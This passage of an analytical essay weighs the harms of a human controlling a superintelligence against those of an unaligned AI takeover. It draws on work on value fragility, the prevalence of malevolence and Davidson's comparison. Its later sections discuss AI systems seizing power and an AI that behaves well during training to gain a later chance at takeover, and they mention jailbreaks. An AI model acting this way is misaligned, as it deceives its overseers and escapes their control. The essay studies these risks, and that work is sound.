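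Herd accepts that the early years could be rough, and mainly tries to predict the long-run outcome. A controller could protect his enemies from his own temper by forbidding the superintelligence to carry out any irreversible punishment for ten years. But he would have to want that restraint before he had calmed down, and he could cancel the order whenever he got angry unless he had made it binding on himself.

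## Would values that agree in ordinary life still agree when a superintelligence acts on them?

A controller who had calmed down and forgiven his enemies would still have to decide what to do with the future. Kind people agree about most of the choices they face today, such as whether to feed a starving child. They might disagree far more about what to build with almost unlimited power. Yudkowsky has argued that with that much power, even small differences in values could ruin nearly everything.

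### Why a small omission might matter so much

Yudkowsky calls value "fragile" because he thinks human values have many parts, and that losing just one of the crucial ones could make the future almost worthless. *An even deeper atheism*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, discusses some of Yudkowsky's examples. A mind that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. A mind that didn't care about contact with reality might put everyone into experience machines, where people feel that they have friends and achievements but have neither. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three values whose loss would do the most damage.

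The reasoning is a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim for it. Two measures can agree in every familiar case and still disagree about the best possible case. Suppose Ann judges a life by how pleasant it is, while Ben counts only pleasure that comes from real things, such as real friends and real discoveries.

| Life | Pleasure (Ann's score) | Share from real things | Ben's score |
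|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |
| Ordinary comfort | 6 | 90% | 5.4 |
| Wealth and good health | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Best real life a superintelligence could provide | 50 | 90% | 45 |
| Simulated bliss | 1,000 | 0% | 0 |

Ann and Ben rank the first three lives in the same order, so they would probably support the same policies and never notice that they disagree. A superintelligence could offer the last two lives as well. One acting on Ann's values would choose simulated bliss, which is worth nothing to Ben, while one acting on Ben's would choose the best real life, which gives Ann only 5 percent of what she could have had.

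In the extreme version of this argument, the future that scores highest on one measure is no better on the other than a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith says the argument is not airtight, and that its defenders need to explain much more about when the two measures stop being correlated.

The size of the loss depends on how the values differ. *Formalizing the fragility of values* points out that reversing a single sign in a description of our values would produce the worst possible future, yet small changes usually have small effects. If Ann wants a room at 20 degrees and Ben wants it at 21, a machine that gives Ann exactly what she wants leaves the room one degree too cold for Ben. The danger comes mainly from leaving a value out altogether.

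Human controllers may rarely lack an essential value. The AI researcher Katja Grace, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares values to faces. A face without a nose hardly looks human, but programs that learn to draw faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. Likewise, most people get bored, feel some sympathy and care whether anybody is conscious, which covers all three values on Yudkowsky's short list. A controller who lacked sympathy would be a dangerous exception.

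### Are people paperclip maximisers to one another?

The argument for fragility doesn't specify how small a difference in values must be to be harmless, so Carlsmith asks why it should apply to AIs but not to humans. Some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with life in an experience machine. If they still thought so after careful reflection, their ideal future would be about as worthless by Yudkowsky's standards as one full of paperclips. Humans have similar genes, brains and upbringings, but Carlsmith says nobody has shown that these similarities are enough to prevent the problem.

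Values that agree in ordinary life may not agree when a superintelligence acts on them. In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that different moral systems agree about familiar cases because people built them to fit the same ordinary judgements, such as that stealing from the poor is wrong, but that they diverge in extreme cases. He compares them to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track through the city and then split towards opposite ends of the region. He suggests that utilitarianism, taken far enough, would fill the universe with rats on heroin, and religious morality would have us sing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

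Carlsmith gives a more serious example than Alexander's joke. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering. Both would pay for the same hospital. With unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, but negative utilitarians might end all life so that nobody could suffer. A controller could therefore do this out of compassion, which is one of the values in the common core.

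Most people's values are also partly about themselves. Bob wants good things for himself and his family, and Sally wants them for herself and hers. Their values are the same in form, but a universe arranged for Bob might contain very little for Sally.

Carlsmith takes this reasoning to a deliberately absurd conclusion. If every small difference in values ruins the future, the only safe dictator would be you at this exact moment. You couldn't trust anyone else. You couldn't even trust your future self, because a book or a love affair might change your values slightly.

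He disagrees. He thinks "tons of humans would do way better-than-paperclips", both by not killing everyone and by making the future a good place to live. If he is right, at least some differences between minds are survivable, and the differences between humans and some AIs might be too.

Carlsmith also doubts that values are the whole problem. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because nobody has enough power to remake the world alone. A single controller of superintelligence would have that power, and everyone else would have to live with the ways his values differed from theirs.

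### Would people agree if they thought for long enough?

Differences between people might shrink if they had centuries to think and a superintelligence to correct their mistakes. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd predicts that most people would end up with "roughly libertarian utilitarianism". He means that a ruler would keep a great deal for himself and his projects but would, on balance, value the freedom and wellbeing of every being that can feel. Herd thinks typical human drives lead to this view when people think them through, though he doesn't claim that it is the moral truth. He allows for exceptions, such as a ruler who wants an empty universe for the solitude.

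Herd also thinks a dull future would be unlikely to last. He finds it hard to imagine someone filling the universe with suburbs or corporate boardrooms and never thinking of anything better. One reader replied that this is like a Christian being unable to imagine anyone going forever without turning to God. The end point Herd predicts is quite close to his own values, which is a reason to be cautious about his prediction.

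In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill report that many readers of their drafts shared his optimism and thought even a dictator would probably work out what is good and then do it. Moorhouse and MacAskill disagree, partly because people have done very little moral reflection so far. Small differences in values could grow with more reflection, just as two people who set off from the same spot in directions 10 degrees apart are less than 2 metres apart after 10 metres but about 17 miles apart after 100 miles.

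Much of today's agreement is also about things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as health and money. Some of it comes from social pressure, which a controller of superintelligence would not feel. For example, the Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 after its president announced a divine revelation. The US government had been pressing the church to end the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

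Even complete agreement on a moral theory might not be enough. Two classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of mind can have them. If they preferred slightly different kinds of bliss, each might regard a universe filled with the other's kind as mostly wasted. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if there is no objective moral truth, nothing guides different people to the same answer. If there is one, most people would probably find it so strange that they might not act on it or even want to learn it.

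Many disagreements are about facts, and honest advice should help with those. In an exchange on *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, one person denied that all human values would converge after reflection. Another replied that a Catholic and someone who cares only about pleasure might well agree in the end because, in this person's view, Catholicism is false and would not survive clear thinking. A Catholic would dispute that, but a truthful superintelligence might resolve disagreements of this kind, which may include the one over the sincere enforcer's belief that alcohol damages the soul.

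But the controller would have to want his beliefs tested. Politicians usually choose advisers who already share their outlook, and ask them how to achieve their aims, not whether the aims are wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that people today would most often dismiss deep moral reflection as senseless, expect it not to change their views, or be put off by how alien it might make them. After long reflection, you might conclude that your partner's happiness matters no more than a stranger's, and that you should spend the money for your partner's birthday present on somebody else. Few people would take that advice now, and the superintelligence might not be able to explain it to them, just as we would struggle to explain online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

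### When selfish wants run out

A ruler might benefit others without changing his values if his selfish wants were cheap to satisfy. A second house usually matters less to its owner than the first, and a fiftieth hardly matters at all. Suppose a ruler who has spent *x* dollars on himself values the next dollar he spends on himself at 1/*x*, and always values a dollar spent on other people at one millionth. He spends the first million dollars on himself, because until then each dollar is worth more to him that way, and spends the rest on others. If he has a billion dollars, they get 99.9 percent of it, even though he cares about them very little.

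*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* likewise suggests that most people might be all right even under an extreme dictatorship, because a superintelligence could create so much abundance. That abundance is probably the best reason to expect a human controller to provide everyone with food, medicine and a comfortable home.

It is a weaker reason to expect that everything else would be used well. Today's billionaires have about $16 trillion, which would bring in roughly $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income. Some selfish wants may have no natural limit. A ruler might collect galaxies, build ever more shrines to himself, or want a thousand blissful copies of himself twice as much as he wants 500.

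As wealth grows, more of it goes to whichever wants are hardest to satisfy, and those needn't be kind. In the example above, the ruler's second want could just as easily be to spread his religion, and he would then spend 99.9 percent of the money on that.

If power were divided, people with different values could trade. A group that wanted a pleasant human civilisation might be content with the Milky Way, while one that wanted as much happiness as possible could take the other galaxies. Each would get nearly everything it wanted. Moorhouse and MacAskill think trades like this are the most likely route to a future close to the best possible, although groups that can bargain can also threaten one another.

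Under a single controller, nobody else would have anything to trade. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that the best number of powerholders for reaching a near-best future is between 10,000 and a million, if they differ as much as randomly chosen people do. The estimate leaves out other objections to concentrated power, such as its unfairness.

### A ruler who doesn't maximise anything

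The fragility argument assumes that somebody pushes the universe as far as possible towards a single goal, but people rarely pursue one goal so single-mindedly. A ruler might ask the superintelligence to cure cancer, look at the result, and then ask for cheaper housing. If it proposed putting everyone into experience machines, he could be as horrified as anyone else and refuse. He might also leave people to run their own lives, in which case the future would reflect their values as well as his.

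This reply works well against the most bizarre scenarios, but it depends on what the ruler asks for. If he told the superintelligence to make everyone as happy as possible and didn't check how, it would maximise happiness on his behalf. A long series of small changes could also lead to an outcome he would have rejected at the start, especially if each change altered what he liked. A ruler who fixed only the problems he recognised might also leave serious wrongs in place.

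### Wonderful, but far short of the best

The *Better Futures* essays argue that such mistakes are easy to make. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to live almost as they like, with no war and a flourishing natural world. Even there, people could miss a grave flaw in their society, as many people in the past failed to notice that slavery was wrong. It might treat digital minds as property, for example, or be far smaller than it should be.

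Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest, as a simple model, that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, so a low score on one makes the total low. Suppose the future under a kind ruler scores 0.9 out of 1 on each of happiness, freedom, health and knowledge, but 0.05 on the treatment of digital minds. Multiplying the scores gives about 3 percent of the best possible value. Averaging them would give 73 percent, so the size of the loss depends heavily on whether multiplication is the right model.

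A lot also depends on scale. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. People who don't mind leaving distant galaxies empty will be much easier to satisfy. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider several views that seem easy to satisfy in this way, and find most of them implausible or surprisingly hard to satisfy. On one kind of view, even a tiny proportion of suffering would make a nearly perfect universe a failure.

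They admit that their conclusion isn't intuitive. It implies that we should prefer a gamble with a 60 percent chance of a near-best future and a 40 percent chance of extinction to many futures that seem wonderful, even if we could have one of those for certain. Plenty of people would refuse, and for them, avoiding disaster is most of what matters.

Improving the futures in which humanity survives can matter far more than preventing catastrophe. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes, for illustration, that humanity has an 80 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe and would then achieve 10 percent of the value possible. Removing all risk of catastrophe would add 2 percentage points to the expected value of the future (20 percent of 10). Making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 72 (80 percent of the missing 90). MacAskill himself estimates that humanity, if it survives,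 would achieve 5 to 10 percent of the best achievable value.

A future worth 5 percent on this scale could still be far better than the present. The common core may therefore be enough to prevent a disaster that everyone would recognise, at least under a ruler with ordinary sympathy and no extreme theory, but not enough to secure most of what the future could be worth. Almost everyone, even people with very different ideals, would put curing diseases and ending poverty near the top of a list of improvements they wanted. Their lists would differ further down, and the controller would act only on their own.

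## Is the worst human controller better than an unaligned AI?

Some people given control of a superintelligence might use it to make others suffer rather than to cure diseases. After the failed plot to kill Hitler in 1944, executioners hanged the plotters with piano wire and filmed their deaths, on his instructions. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) cites the recollection of his minister Albert Speer that Hitler loved the film and watched it repeatedly. An AI that was indifferent to people might kill them all, but it would take no pleasure in their suffering.

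The worst human controller would therefore probably be worse than an AI that merely lacked human values. How much this matters depends on how likely such a person is to gain control and on what an unaligned AI would do.

### How many people lack the common core?

Althaus and Baumann focus on four malevolent traits. Psychopaths are callous and impulsive, and feel no guilt. Narcissists overestimate their importance and crave admiration. Machiavellian people manipulate others and care little about right and wrong, and sadists enjoy making others suffer. The traits tend to occur together, and everyone has them to some degree. For example, many people enjoy seeing a politician they dislike embarrassed, but very few would enjoy watching that politician being tortured.

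*What is malevolence?* defines malevolence more broadly, as a tendency to disvalue other people's well-being or fail to value it. A ruler who merely fails to value others' well-being resembles an indifferent AI, while one who disvalues it would go out of his way to hurt them.

The best figures are for psychopathy. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled 16 samples with 11,497 adults from outside prisons and clinics. Overall, 4.5 percent counted as psychopaths, but the rate in individual samples ranged from 0 to 21 percent. The rate was 7.9 percent among men and 2.9 percent among women, and did not differ significantly between countries. It was only 1.2 percent in studies that used the standard clinical checklist, which relies on an interview and a person's records.

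These figures may miss the people who matter most here. Researchers developed the checklist in prisons, and it gives points for things like juvenile delinquency. Althaus and Baumann worry more about someone who is cruel and manipulative but has good self-control. Such a person can stay out of prison and has no reason to see a therapist, so nobody diagnoses them.

Estimates for sadism are rougher. According to *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, about 7 percent of people in student samples report a mild form, and 2 to 5 percent of people get sexual gratification from inflicting pain. Some of the second group presumably do so only with willing partners, but people may also hide such tastes from researchers. Buhler (2025), in *Understanding Sadism*, argues that some people prefer there to be more suffering, at least under some conditions. Nobody knows how many of them would act on that preference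 if they had unlimited power.

### Do malevolent people get power more often?

Narcissistic and Machiavellian people are more likely to seek power, and in a country without the rule of law they have an advantage over rivals who are reluctant to betray or kill. They can also be hard to recognise. Harry Truman said he thought Stalin would keep his agreements, although Althaus and Baumann note that leaders sometimes say such things for political reasons.

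Sanz-García and colleagues found psychopathy in 12.9 percent of people sampled from companies and professional bodies, compared with 1.9 percent of the wider community. The difference remained after they adjusted for the test each study used. But the higher figure comes from only three samples totaling 668 people, and one of these was an advertising agency where almost half the participants were junior staff. The rate among university students, few of whom have much power, was 8.1 percent.

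The same paper describes an online survey of 5,400 people by the psychologist Kevin Dutton. Chief executives were among the ten occupations with the most psychopathic traits in Britain, but so were priests and chefs.

Malevolent traits can also hold people back. A meta-analysis described by Hedrih (2026) in *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* found that people with more psychopathic traits did their jobs worse and did more things that harmed their employers. This is evidence against such traits being a general advantage at work, though people who do a job badly can still get promoted.

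*Leadership and the dark triad of personality* suggests one way they might rise. In three experiments with 981 people in all, those who scored high on psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism responded to doubts about themselves with hostility, which made them more eager to lead. In other studies, people who were unsure of their own identity were more likely to support leaders with psychopathic traits. A society in upheaval might contain many such supporters.

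Some dictators have been strikingly malevolent, but it is hard to count them fairly. Althaus and Baumann concede that historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm. They also point to autocratic systems that produced comparatively benevolent leaders, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Marcus Aurelius.

A malevolent person's chance of gaining power probably depends heavily on the route. A coup rewards people who are willing to terrorize others, whereas a company board might reject a candidate for chief executive who frightened the staff. None of these studies shows how much more likely a malevolent person would be to take control of a superintelligence.

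### A bet on who takes control

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent of people are malevolent and that each of them is ten times as likely as anyone else to take control. As in the granary example, the 10 malevolent people in a group of 1,000 count as 100, alongside the other 990. The chance that the controller is malevolent is therefore 100 in 1,090, or 9.2 percent.

Now count the world under a good ruler as +1 and the world under an indifferent AI that leaves nothing of value as 0. Count the world under a cruel ruler as −*k*, so that a *k* of 5 means it is five times as bad as the good ruler's world is good. If every malevolent ruler is cruel and everyone else is good, the expected value of human control is

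0.908 − 0.092*k*

This is above zero only if *k* is below 9.9. Someone who thinks an hour of agony and an hour of bliss cancel out might set *k* at 1 and choose the human. Someone who would refuse an hour of the worst torture, even for 100 hours of bliss, might set it above 100 and choose the AI.

The answer changes a lot with the other assumptions too. In the table, each row changes one assumption and leaves the rest alone.

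| Assumption changed | Chance of a malevolent controller | Human control is better if *k* is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 9.9 |
| Malevolent people are no more likely than others to take control | 1% | 99 |
| They are 50 times as likely | 34% | 2.0 |
| 4.5 percent of people are malevolent | 32% | 2.1 |
| Only one malevolent ruler in ten is cruel, and the others leave nothing of value | 9.2% | 99 |
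| The good ruler's world is worth 0.1 | 9.2% | 1.0 |
| The AI's world is worth 0.25 | 9.2% | 7.2 |
| The AI's world is worth −1 | 9.2% | 20.8 |

The row for a good ruler worth 0.1 is included because even kind people might miss most of what the future could offer. If a sadist would use the whole universe for cruelty but a kind ruler would leave most of it empty, the sadist would do far more harm than the kind ruler would do good.

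A sadist might not want to use the whole universe, however. One LessWrong commenter on the Forethought essay thought that power-hungry people rarely care strongly about places they will never see, so life would be bad near the dictator but fairly good in distant galaxies. Another replied that such a ruler would have no reason to let anyone live freely out there, since he could send machines to collect the resources. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* says that, by default, it seems very unlikely that anyone would sadistically create suffering on an astronomical scale.

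The example also leaves out fanatics, who might torture people out of conviction without having malevolent traits. Including them would raise the chance of a cruel ruler.

### Davidson's comparison

Davidson's Forethought essay first compares a typical AI with a typical human, and favours the AI. He finds today's models more patient, honest and selfless than people, and thinks this results from their training. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for being selfish whenever they could get away with it. People still gain from selfishness because nobody can always watch them or see their thoughts. Developers can choose an AI's training data, monitor its behaviour much more closely, and try to reward only good conduct.

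A typical AI might never seize power, and a typical human wouldn't either. If an AI did take over, something must have gone wrong in its training, so its values would probably be worse than the average AI's. A human who took over would also probably be worse than the average human, because people willing to seize the world for themselves tend to be self-obsessed and callous.

Whether a human or an AI controller would be worse depends partly on how widely the values of each group vary. We know roughly what people care about, such as friendship, love and games, but much less about what future AIs will care about. If AI values vary more, the AIs that seize power could be worse than the humans who do, even if the average AI is better than the average human. Suppose we score everyone's values on a scale where higher is better, and the scores follow bell curves. Humans average 50, with a standard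 deviation of 10, and AIs average 60, with a standard deviation of 30. If only those who score below 30 would seize power, the humans who seize power average about 26 and the AIs about 14.

Davidson describes this possibility but doubts that takeovers would work this way. He thinks whether someone seizes power depends mainly on their respect for laws and other people's freedom, and less on what they want for the world. An AI could want people to flourish and still take over because it lacked that respect. A takeover would then show that developers had failed to make the AI cooperative, but would be weaker evidence about its other values. Davidson also expects AIs to care about things that humans recognise, because he thinks both learn much the same concepts.

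He thinks sadism and revenge are human dangers, because an AI with alien goals would not want anyone to suffer for its own sake, and developers will try not to reward cruelty. He also thinks a human ruler who did not take advice from an AI would be more likely to make disastrous mistakes, for instance when dealing with threats from other powerful agents. In the human's favour, he argues, much as Herd does, that callous people would have less reason to hurt others once they had everything.

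Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad, but he has doubts because future AIs may learn mostly from tasks that a computer can mark automatically, such as programming. This would reward speed and efficient use of resources more than kindness, and an AI with those drives might turn the future into something worthless. To reduce the risk, he suggests training a programming AI in a simulated company, where evaluators would sometimes check how it treated colleagues and customers.

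### How much does good behaviour prove?

Several readers thought Davidson trusted training too much. A clever AI that wanted only paperclips would behave well during training, because this would bring it closer to a chance to take over. Training rewards what an AI does, so it might not distinguish this AI from a kind one.

Developers can also instil the wrong goal by accident. One program meant to spot tumours in photographs learned to spot the measuring sticks beside them. A defender of Davidson replied that people understand measuring sticks, so such cases don't show that an AI's goals would be alien. The critic accepted this, but expected the mistaken goals of more advanced systems to be harder to understand.

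Another critic thought that Claude, Anthropic's model, was only playing a nice character. Someone answered that a person who plays a character in every situation has become that character. But no AI has ever controlled the world, so Claude's record of good behaviour does not cover that situation.

The disagreement depends largely on how hard it is to give an AI good values, and a takeover would be evidence that it is hard. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that it is easy. If it is easy, an AI has a 10 percent chance of taking over, and a world it controlled would be worth 0.8. If it is hard, the chance of a takeover is 60 percent, and the AI's world would be worth nothing. Before any takeover, we would expect an AI's world to be worth 0.4. After one, the chance that it is easy falls to 14 percent (0.05 out of 0.35), and the expected value falls to about 0.11.

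One reader argued in Davidson's favour that someone deciding whether to work on alignment should mostly compare cases where alignment barely fails with cases where it barely succeeds. An almost aligned AI might keep a good deal of human morality.

### Could an unaligned AI create something of value?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks that some unaligned AIs would make good successors to humanity. He imagines a simulated planet where intelligent beings evolve and build a civilisation. They would be unaligned AIs, because nobody had given them our values, but they would have developed much as we did. Christiano finds the golden rule compelling even for aliens, and thinks that handing such beings our world could be better than accepting a 10 percent risk of extinction to build an aligned AI. He would first check that they were willing to do the same for others.

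He tentatively guesses that good successors could recover about 25 percent of the value we lose by building unaligned AI, but says that more thought could move this guess to zero or above 90 percent.

Christiano does not think every AI would be an acceptable successor to humans. He says AIs might resemble an automated PepsiCo maximising its profits as easily as they might make art among the stars, which is what people who compare them with their children expect. He also separates whether an AI deserves kind treatment from whether we should welcome what it wants. A conscious AI might suffer if we treated it badly, yet still want a future that was worthless to everyone else. He would much rather build an aligned AI, because people could then take their time before deciding whether to hand anything over.

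Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, is more sympathetic to unaligned AIs. He points out that octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive worm more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness has evolved more than once, it may not be rare, and advanced AIs may well have it. Even AIs that wanted paperclips might enjoy getting them, much as people enjoy getting an expensive watch. AIs trained on human writing would probably also share many human ideas about what is valuable.

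Barnett adds that most people don't try to fill the world with happiness. They mostly want good things for themselves and their families, and they breed animals to eat them. So he thinks it is unclear whether aligned AI would be better than unaligned AI on a utilitarian view. He still thinks alignment is clearly good for people alive today, because an aligned AI would be much more likely to protect them.

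Critics replied that deliberate efforts to create well-being would probably produce far more of it than would arise as a by-product of making paperclips, and at least some humans want to make that effort. To illustrate, one critic imagined a million possible sets of values, of which humanity holds 1,000, including yours. An aligned AI that gave each of the 1,000 an equal share of the future would give yours one part in 1,000, while an unaligned AI with values drawn at random from the million would give yours one part in a million on average.

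This reply is weaker when a single human is in control. A ruler chosen at random from those 1,000 groups would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing your values, so you would get either everything or nothing, even though the average is the same.

Barnett asked whether the same reasoning would make us fear our grandchildren, since values also change between generations. The critic answered that we have much more in common with future humans than with an unaligned AI. That is also a reason to prefer most human controllers over the AI.

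### What AIs value so far

Existing models know a lot about human morality. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave 500 moral questions to people and to several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. These three matched the majority human answer 88 to 89 percent of the time, but the models' reasons often differed from people's. On everyday moral questions, the principles chosen by a person and a model overlapped by an average of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.42 for two people.

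A model's answers to questions are also weak evidence of how it would act. Machidon and colleagues caution that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer. One of Davidson's readers pointed out that users can easily get around a model's niceness with jailbreaks, prompts written to defeat its safeguards.

### Extinction, average value and suffering

If the aim is to avoid extinction, a human controller is the better choice. Most of what people want beyond physical comfort involves other people, whether it's love or having everyone cower before them. Even a sadist needs victims, while an unaligned AI might have no use for humans at all.

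One of Davidson's readers disagreed, arguing that Hitler might well have killed more than 95 percent of humanity if he could have replaced people with machines he liked better. AI companions could also be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than people, so a ruler might not need human company. Someone else replied that even a few survivors would leave a chance of a better world later, whereas extinction would be permanent.

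Malevolent people could also cause extinction through carelessness. Althaus and Baumann note that such people tend to take more risks, so they might ignore warning signs and build an AI they could not control. The world would then have had a malevolent leader and still ended up with an unaligned AI.

A ranking by average value is much less certain. The human ranks higher if the AI would leave nothing of value and *k* is below 9.9. The AI ranks higher if Davidson is right about its values, if malevolent people have a very large advantage in gaining power, or if extreme suffering matters far more than happiness. If the AI's world were worth more than 0.91, the AI would rank higher even if malevolent rulers caused no suffering.

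If the aim is to avoid the worst suffering, an indifferent AI is safer than a vengeful human ruler. The ruler might keep enemies alive to make them suffer, whereas the AI would have no wish to punish anyone, and a quick extinction would at least end people's pain.

An unaligned AI could still cause enormous suffering without meaning to. Pain steers animals away from harm, so an AI might build huge numbers of workers that felt pain if this made them work better. A human ruler might at least feel sorry for them. A partly aligned AI that wanted humanity to survive but did not care about happiness might keep people alive in terrible conditions and never let them die.

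Better screening would make a human controller safer by all three measures. Althaus and Baumann want tests of character that a clever candidate can't fake, perhaps by questioning former colleagues. In the example, if screening made malevolent people only twice as likely as others to gain control, rather than ten times as likely, the chance of a malevolent controller would fall from 9.2 to 2 percent. Human control would then be better for any *k* below 49.5. But screening works only if somebody can reject the candidate, so it wouldn't stop a person who had already seized control.
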